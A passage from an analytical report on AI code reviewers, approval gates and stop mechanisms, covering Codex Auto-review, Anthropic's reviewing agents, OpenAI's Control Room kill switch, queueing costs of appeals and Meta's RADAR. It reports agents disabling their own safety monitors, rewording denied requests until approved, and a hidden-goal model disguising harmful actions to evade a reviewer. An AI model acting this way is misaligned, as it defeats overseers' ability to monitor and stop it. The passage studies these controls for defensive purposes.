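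The missing detail matters because the precision a blocking reviewer needs depends on how long a mistaken block lasts. If engineers heed half of the correct warnings, as in the first version of the Friday example, and a mistaken block costs $500, blocking beats warning once the reviewer's precision is above about 4%. If nobody can lift the block overnight and the delay costs $20,000, the threshold rises to about 62%. The same reviewer could therefore be easy to justify at a company where a security engineer answers appeals in ten minutes but a bad idea at one where appeals wait until Monday.

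### Auto-review

In April 2026 OpenAI gave a model a different kind of authority, over what its coding agent, Codex, may do while it works. Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit one designated folder and run commands on the local machine. Anything beyond that, such as fetching a web page, used to need the user's approval, unless the user chose Full Access, a mode that removed all the sandbox's limits.

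Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that constant requests for approval made users less safe. Some users switched to Full Access. Others approved commands they didn't understand, and a sizeable minority wrote a standing exception for every command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One user had set the system to always allow a command that starts another Codex agent with no restrictions.

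Auto-review has a separate AI agent, instead of the user, approve or deny actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the company's security policy and the action's likely effect. Unlike a fixed rule, it may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. OpenAI separated the reviewer from the working agent because the working agent, trained to finish tasks, tends to treat a refusal as another obstacle.

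OpenAI illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from its own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved the action | 713 |
| Auto-review denied it and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied it and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times under the old arrangement. It now does so three times, consistent with the company's estimate of roughly 200 times fewer stops. The new arrangement can block Codex but not the user, who still decides the three remaining cases. The system halts the session after repeated denials, which limits how long an agent can keep rewording a request to get it approved.

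In OpenAI's tests, the AI reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% were false stops if the users were right. But OpenAI's team had also found users approving things without understanding them, so some of those denials may have been the better decision.

Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, so the team used invented cases to measure what the reviewer misses. Auto-review denied 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent exceeds its instructions by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. In the main categories of attack, it denied 99.3% of actions prompted by text an attacker had planted. That rate fell to 90.2% when the team added attacks that delete or tamper with data. The developers think most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny.

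These figures don't show what share of denials are correct, because that depends on how many harmful actions Codex attempts. Suppose Auto-review also catches 90.3% of harmful actions in real use. If one in 1,000 of the 720 reviewed actions is harmful, only about 9% of the seven denials in the table are correct, and Auto-review approves about seven harmful actions in every million actions Codex takes. If one in 200 is harmful, about 46% of the denials are correct, and Auto-review approves about 35 harmful actions per million.

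The most important comparison is between Auto-review and the users it replaced, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the invented cases a person would have refused. To do better, users would have to refuse more than nine in ten harmful requests while answering 720 prompts for every 10,000 actions, which seems unlikely given the evidence from hospitals. Auto-review probably does better than tired users did, but that is a lower standard than what an attentive user could do.

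Its developers state two limits. Testers misled it into approving commands, so it doesn't guarantee security. It also can't protect against a model that is deliberately hiding its aims, because it sees only requests to leave the sandbox. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it.

### Earning the power to approve

AI reviewers with the power to approve raise a separate problem. Where GitHub administrators have let Copilot's approval count, it can take the place of a colleague's. Mistaken approvals are harder to catch than mistaken blocks because the author is pleased and has no reason to complain, so nobody hears of the mistake until something breaks.

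Anthropic divides its code by risk. Some entire codebases require strict human approval, and agents can clear changes in others. This seems sensible given the Friday figures. About one in 941 changes that the reviewer clears has a serious fault. If a colleague would catch half of those faults, reading one cleared change saves an average of about $11, but half an hour of that colleague's time costs $50, so the reading isn't worth doing. If the change could permanently delete customer data, at $2 million a fault, the same reading saves an average of about $1,060, far more than it costs. The calculation fails if AI writes the code and shares the reviewer's blind spots, because then more than one in 941 cleared changes will have a serious fault.

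Anthropic extends the same idea to project plans. Claude assesses the security risk of a proposed project, and if it rates the launch as low enough risk, the team may approve its own project. Claude's rating therefore determines how much authority the team has. Wrongly rating a project as risky leads to an unnecessary human review, but wrongly rating it as safe lets it skip a review it needs. Claude should therefore need much more confidence to call a project safe than to call it risky.

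A new reviewing agent at Anthropic starts in "shadow mode", in which its comments go to a person for approval until it has earned trust. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past it. In the Friday example, a month of shadow mode would produce about 240 flags, enough for a decent estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to observe, since the firm learns of a missed fault only when it causes trouble, about once a week. Planting faults is a quicker way to estimate it. If the reviewer catches 90 out of 100 planted faults, the firm can be fairly confident that the reviewer's recall on faults of that kind is between about 83% and 94%. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, though, particularly if the people planting them think of the same tricks as the model.

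After the trial, Anthropic logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Weighting the sample makes it much more likely to include a faulty change. Suppose the firm has time to read 47 of its 941 cleared changes a week, one of which has a serious fault. A random sample has a 5% chance of including it. If four-fifths of serious faults occur in the riskiest tenth of changes and the firm picks all 47 from that tenth, the chance rises to 40%. Even then most faults get through, so sampling is better for judging the reviewer than for catching individual mistakes.

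Anthropic's agents now make substantive comments on 54% of changes, up from 16%. Clinton attributes this to growing confidence in the findings, since an agent must now write a proof that its finding is valid. Under OpenAI's formula, more findings become worth raising because the proof makes them easier for the author to verify and more likely to be right. The proof also gives an engineer who disagrees something specific to refute. But the rise isn't enough to conclude that the code became safer, and it could partly reflect more faults in the code as AI wrote more of it.

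Anthropic also estimates that its current reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This is a useful test because those bugs did real damage, but the result may not hold for new code, since authors may write differently once they know that the agents will review it.

All these figures come from companies reporting on their own reviewers, and Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the models involved. Cloudflare's 0.6%, though flawed, is one of the few published figures for how often people override a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues list user overrides among what they monitor for Auto-review but give no number, and Clinton doesn't report how many sampled approvals were wrong. A company that logs every approval could publish both numbers without revealing any code.

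### Stopping a research job

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a central system for tracking the company's research jobs, including training and testing runs, and for stopping them while they are running if a safety or security concern arises.

A job first registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running that model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that either a person or a monitoring system can order a stop. The researcher's program keeps running after that, but every request it makes to a model fails. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

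According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI put the stop in the software that serves the models rather than in the researchers' code, because many teams write that code and change it often. The serving software is more uniform, and every request has to pass through it. Researchers can therefore rewrite an experiment as freely as before without touching the mechanism that can stop it.

This separation matters for AI agents as well. In October 2026, two of OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs, one of them after taking a routine instruction as permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Authority over a task does not give an agent, or the researcher who started the task, authority over the check on it.

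Control Room fails closed, so if it breaks down or an attacker disables it, models refuse all research requests until it returns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The software firm's reviewer can fail open because its breakdowns are usually accidents, but an agent under investigation may have a reason to make Control Room break down. However, one fault in Control Room could halt research across the company.

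It isn't clear who can restart a stopped job. The accounts in The Indian Express and ETV Bharat explain how a job stops but don't answer this question. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to its next stage, with some decisions going to the Safety Advisory Group, but that review covers a model's progress, not individual jobs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI hasn't published how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

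OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that watches an agent over a long session, because a series of steps can add up to something nobody would approve even if each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The pause is a soft stop for the user, who may let the agent continue after finding that the alarm was false.

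The stricter approach puts the burden of proof on the team. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), teams are expected to pause flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The job is therefore paused if the team is asleep or unsure, whereas it would keep running under a rule that required proof of danger.

If the job keeps running during those 30 minutes, the rule allows some danger in exchange for fewer interruptions. Suppose a pause wastes $2,000 of computing time, and one flag in 50 is real. Pausing immediately wastes an average of $1,960 per flag, so it is the better policy if a real incident would do more than $98,000 of damage in half an hour. An agent breaking into another company's systems could easily do that much damage, but one that is only wasting its budget would do far less.

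OpenAI's session monitor looks for an agent getting around either a constraint set by the user or a safety boundary. Letting users resume their own sessions makes sense for the first, because they gave the agent its instructions, can tell whether it has broken them, and can waive their own constraints. But the safety boundary is the company's, and a researcher who wants the experiment to finish is badly placed to decide that crossing it was harmless.

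Control Room's registration step offers a better candidate. Every research job in which an AI agent uses a model must have an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration, so the present ones may be thin. Even so, a genuine alarm is evidence against the argument that justified approving the job. The person who approved it, or someone else outside the project, should decide whether that argument still holds before the job restarts. The researcher should be able to present evidence that the alarm was false, which may take only a few minutes for a cheap and harmless experiment.

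## What stricter gates cost in throughput

A researcher with evidence that a stop was a false alarm still has to wait until someone outside the project is free to hear it. Every override that depends on a second person has the same problem. Throughput is the amount of work that gets through a process in a given time, and a stricter gate lowers it in four ways:

1. The check takes time to run.
2. Blocked work waits for a person to hear the appeal.
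3. Authors abandon sound work.
4. Authors move work to routes that the check doesn't cover.

Most AI reviewers run quickly. If the software firm's reviewer took as long as Cloudflare's typical review, a little under four minutes, it would run for about 60 hours a week to review 1,000 changes, and the authors could do other work while it ran. The wait for an appeal can also be short, but it grows far faster than the number of blocks. The amount of abandoned and diverted work depends partly on that wait, because people who expect to lose a day are more likely to give up or look for a way around the check.

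### Why waiting dominates

Suppose that every author the reviewer blocks appeals to the colleague on call, and that an appeal takes 30 minutes on average, twice the earlier assumption. The 59 blocks a week then fill 29.5 of the colleague's 40 hours, or 74%. Appeals can still be delayed, even though the colleague is free a quarter of the time, because blocks come in clusters. If three authors appeal at once, two of them have to wait, even if the colleague was idle earlier in the week.

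The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the size of the effect. Let *S* be the average time an appeal takes, and *u* the share of the colleague's time that appeals fill. The average wait before the colleague starts on an appeal is:

*S* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

With 59 blocks a week, the wait is 0.5 × 0.7375 ÷ 0.2625, or about 1.4 hours. If the platform team tightens the reviewer's instructions and the reviewer then blocks 75 changes a week, appeals fill 94% of the colleague's time and the wait is 0.5 × 0.9375 ÷ 0.0625, or 7.5 hours. So 27% more blocks make the wait more than five times as long.

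| Blocks a week | Share of the colleague's time | Average wait | Total waiting per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| 59 | 74% | 1.4 hours | 83 hours |
| 75 | 94% | 7.5 hours | 563 hours |
| 80 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At 75 blocks, the waiting adds up to about nine times as many hours as the reviewer takes to check all 1,000 changes.

The formula assumes that appeals arrive at random at a steady average rate, that most are short and a few are long, that one person hears them in order, and that nobody gives up. The waits would be half as long if every appeal took exactly 30 minutes, and longer if appeals bunched up before a weekly deadline. The figures are long-run averages, and a queue as busy as the one at 75 blocks takes many weeks to reach its average. Waits are measured in the colleague's working hours, so a 7.5-hour wait usually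 ends the next working day.

The average wait can also be too long for an urgent change. If the Friday change would end an outage that costs $20,000 an hour, a 1.4-hour wait costs $28,000. The colleague should hear urgent appeals first. If one appeal in 20 is urgent, urgent appeals wait about 30 minutes on average even at 75 blocks a week, and the others wait only about 20 minutes longer than they would without this priority. This works only while authors are honest about urgency, so somebody should check afterwards whether the appeals marked urgent really were urgent.

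If a second colleague shares the 75 appeals, the average wait falls from 7.5 hours to about eight minutes. At $100 an hour, the second person costs at most $4,000 a week and saves about 550 hours of waiting, which is worth it if delaying a change by an hour costs more than about $7. Shortening appeals from 30 minutes to 15 also reduces the wait, from 1.4 hours to nine minutes at 59 blocks, so it is worth making the reviewer's evidence quick to read.

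### Approval from outside the team

Many companies send each change to a senior manager or to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that made the change, which approves changes before release. The best-known evidence on this practice comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) draws on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. The report uses cluster analysis to group similar teams, so that teams can compare themselves with the rest of the industry.

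DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that outside approval was associated with slower delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause problems once they are live. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted by the software vendor Kosli, also linked outside approval to slower delivery, as well as to slower recovery from failures, and found no correlation with the change fail rate.

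According to DORA, slow approval makes teams release larger batches less often. If each change has a 1% chance of a serious fault, a batch of ten has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one. An engineer must then search ten changes to find the fault, and undoing the batch also undoes the nine good ones.

The evidence is correlational and may understate what approval boards prevent. DORA notes that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals, so the teams with boards may have had more failures to begin with. A board that prevented some of those failures could still appear ineffective in a survey. The slowdown is easier to believe, because waiting for a meeting delays a change however stable the team was before.

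sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) summarises a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms rejected none in 2019. Even a perfect board would approve 99% of the changes in the Friday example, because 99% of them are sound, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a board is failing. But a board that rejects nothing all year only adds delay, unless the prospect of facing it makes authors more careful.

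DORA still recommends that a colleague review each change during development, that automated tests run early, and that teams flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. It also recommends making the regular process fast enough for emergencies, so that the engineer on Friday wouldn't need an exception.

DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, and concluded that AI mainly amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reported that AI improved throughput but often reduced stability. In 2026, Google Cloud reported that testing and change approvals often become bottlenecks as developers produce code faster. The formula predicts this when the number of changes rises and the number of approvers doesn't.

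### A company whose reviewers couldn't keep up

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

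The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the average load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

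Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the falling percentages give a misleading picture of how much people reviewed. If the "before" shares describe early 2025, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many got no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

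The review queue didn't grow without limit, because the company let more changes skip human review and people spent less effort on many of the rest. Even so, the time from first commit to merge rose across the company. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for author, month and size. The company's measure of success captured the faster output but not the changes in review.

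He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is mildly reassuring about replacing human review with AI review. But counting undone changes misses security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain, and AI review expanded while human review thinned. The company also isn't typical, since it had unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases.

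Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells analytics to software firms. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5% and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024 in public code from 224 organisations working on AI.

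The exception is *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which found that in public projects, review of human-written changes stayed stable, while review of AI agents' changes was less common but improving. Volunteers on a public project can leave a change unmerged for months, so they have less reason to merge unread changes than a company under a productivity target.

### Approving everything or only the exceptions

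If people can't review everything, they might review only what the automation can't settle. A comparison in *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) seems to favour this. The *Playbook* sorted 51 company deployments of AI by how much people were involved. The median productivity gain was 71% under "escalation", where the AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed exceptions or a small sample. It was 30% under "approval", where a person reviewed every output before anyone acted on it.

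The gap is a poor estimate of what a company would gain by switching. Pereira and colleagues included only successful deployments and relied mainly on interviews with executives. They also note that companies tend to use escalation for high-volume tasks where mistakes are recoverable, and approval where the stakes are higher or the regulations stricter. Their figures by business function show how much the task matters. Average gains were 80% in field service, typically under approval, 66% in clinical documentation, where doctors must approve every note, and 50% in claims processing, typically under escalation. At one financial company, people kept refining and checking AI-written marketing material, and the time for a campaign still fell from seven weeks to six hours. Human approval lowers throughput only slightly when each approval is quick and enough people are available.

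*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a person. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built it because the number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, the changes had roughly doubled in size, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

RADAR first asks who or what wrote the change, and excludes sensitive code such as anything covered by US financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the change is to cause a harmful outcome, mainly an incident in the live service, and ranks it against other changes. Only changes below a threshold continue, and the threshold depends on the author:

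| Author of the change | Default threshold |
|---|---|
| A person | Safest 5% |
| An automated tool without special approval | Safest 20% |
| An automated task with a strong safety record | Safest 50% |

Next, a language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a category, such as dead-code removal or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Departments can set their own thresholds, and some purely mechanical edits skip this step because someone has already vetted the tool that makes them.

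Meta then loosened one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't report the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. They also don't compare the rate of harm before and after the threshold moved. They report that more than 535,000 changes reviewed by RADAR were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

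Much of that difference must come from selection, since RADAR takes the changes that the model has already ranked as safe. Adams and colleagues give an example of the model's accuracy in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have an incident rate about a fourteenth as high, even if people reviewed both groups identically. To learn whether RADAR reduces safety, Meta could send a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes. The best evidence so far is a footnote reporting that experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, a judgement that is easier to make after the fact.

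The speed gains are also uncertain. The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. A 35% cut in the median time changes spent in review is more plausible.

### Whether a gate can pay for itself

The strongest speed argument for strict gates is that faults take much longer to fix after release than before, so throughput should count only work that stays done. In the Friday figures, a hard stop with no appeals loses all 50 sound changes a week, or 250 hours of work at $500 a change and $100 an hour. It prevents nine serious faults, so it raises the firm's output if the average fault would take more than about 28 hours of people's time to find and repair. A fault that occupies four engineers for a day exceeds that threshold, but one that somebody can undo in ten minutes falls far below it, so a firm that gets better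 at reversing changes has less reason to block them.

In DORA's 2019 data, faster teams also tended to be more reliable. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report* on the website of the software writer Martin Fowler, the best teams released changes many times a day and had a change failure rate below 15%, compared with 46% to 60% for the worst. In the same data, outside approval was associated with slower delivery and no fewer failures, so if checks helped the fast teams, they were probably automated tests and reviews within the team.

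CircleCI (2026), which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, analysed nearly 28 million runs from September 2025. Activity rose 59% in a year on average, but much less of it reached the main version of the code. Thoughtworks, the consultancy that sponsored the report, writes that the median team ran 15% more on its side branches and 7% less on the main one. Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, and recovering from a failure took 72 minutes on average. By the report's estimate, a team making five changes a day loses an extra 250 hours a year. Both companies sell remedies for this problem, and some failed runs are presumably false alarms. Still, the figures support the idea that faults that reach the main branch greatly reduce throughput, and that catching them earlier would recover some of it.

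The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study is harder to reconcile with the argument. If human review had been preventing a great deal of rework, reducing it should have caused more reversals, and it didn't. The growth in bug fixes gives the argument some support. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes were for old faults or new ones.

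So the argument is reasonable for automated tests that run early and give quick results, but none of these data show that making people wait for approval saves more time than it takes. A firm may still want an approval gate because it prevents rare, very expensive faults, but the gate will probably slow the firm down.

### Tiers by risk

When reviewers are near full capacity, blocking slightly fewer changes can shorten the wait a lot. If the firm with 75 blocks a week turned the least risky quarter of them into comments, the average wait would fall from 7.5 hours to about 1.2. Cloudflare's severity levels and Anthropic's division of its code into stricter and looser areas both reduce blocks in this way. Amazon's reported sign-off rule depends on the author's rank instead of the change's risk, so even a junior engineer's harmless AI-assisted edit has to wait for a senior engineer. Ghostty,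 an open-source terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for, which keeps the queue short but also rejects sound work by strangers.

Tiers are unsafe when the ranking is wrong about the changes that matter most. A model that learned from past incidents has little evidence about new kinds of change. Meta requires a clean record over 60 days before an automated task can use RADAR, but even 300 changes without an incident are compatible with a true incident rate of up to 1%. Meta therefore also caps how many changes each task can release in a day, which limits the damage if a trusted task goes wrong. Tiers are also unsafe if authors can choose their own tier, for example by splitting a risky change into small pieces that each look harmless. The firm should rank related changes together and let the check owner, not the author, decide which kinds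 of work can never be in the lowest tier.

### Earlier checks

An engineer who runs the AI reviewer while she is still writing a change can fix a fault in minutes, without keeping anyone waiting or having to appeal. If engineers resolved a third of the 75 blocks this way before submitting their changes, the average wait for the rest would fall to about 50 minutes. Running the reviewer early also produces more warnings about unfinished work, which add to alert fatigue.

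Relying only on an early check is unsafe because it tests a change against the code as it was at the time, and other people may alter what the change depends on before it is merged. Thoughtworks describes this as a common fault in AI-written code, which may pass its own tests and then fail when combined with the rest of a live system. Authors can also rerun an early check as often as they like, so an AI agent that keeps editing until the reviewer approves may end up with code that has the same fault in a form the reviewer can't detect. The firm should repeat the check when it merges the change, preferably with some tests that authors and their agents can't run in advance.

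### Checking after release

The third way is to let work through and inspect it afterwards. Under RADAR, a person's change that passes the checks can go in immediately, and a colleague reads it later. If it also passes a stricter set of checks, nobody has to read it. Approved changes by automated tools go in after a delay during which a person can still reject them.

Releasing a flagged change immediately removes the wait, and the risk then depends on how far a fault spreads before somebody stops it. Suppose the firm releases the change to 5% of its customers first, and its monitoring detects a fault in half an hour. If a complete outage costs $20,000 an hour, a fault that cuts off those customers costs $500. With a 15% chance of a fault, the release costs $75 on average, compared with $1,500 if the change goes to everybody at once.

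The calculation fails when nobody can undo the harm. If the fault permanently deletes data, and losing every customer's data would cost $2 million, then losing 5% of customers' data costs $100,000, and releasing a flagged change costs $15,000 on average. The calculation fails in the same way for a leaked password, a payment to the wrong account or a published set of model weights. It also fails when nobody would notice the harm. An outage sets off alarms within minutes, but a security hole or a slightly wrong invoice may go undetected for a year, and by then other work depends on it.

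Deferring review doesn't reduce the amount of reading either. Seventy-five changes at 30 minutes each still take 37.5 hours, and if there are more than 80 a week, the unread pile grows just as the queue did. But once their changes are live, the people who wrote them have no reason to press for a review, like the psychologists whose papers were already out. A firm that defers review should therefore limit the backlog by blocking new changes again when, say, 20 live ones are unread.

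Finally, quick reversal has to work when it is needed, unlike Cloudflare's killswitch, which had not been tested and failed. A firm that relies on undoing bad changes should regularly undo a few good ones as a test, while the people who wrote them are at work.
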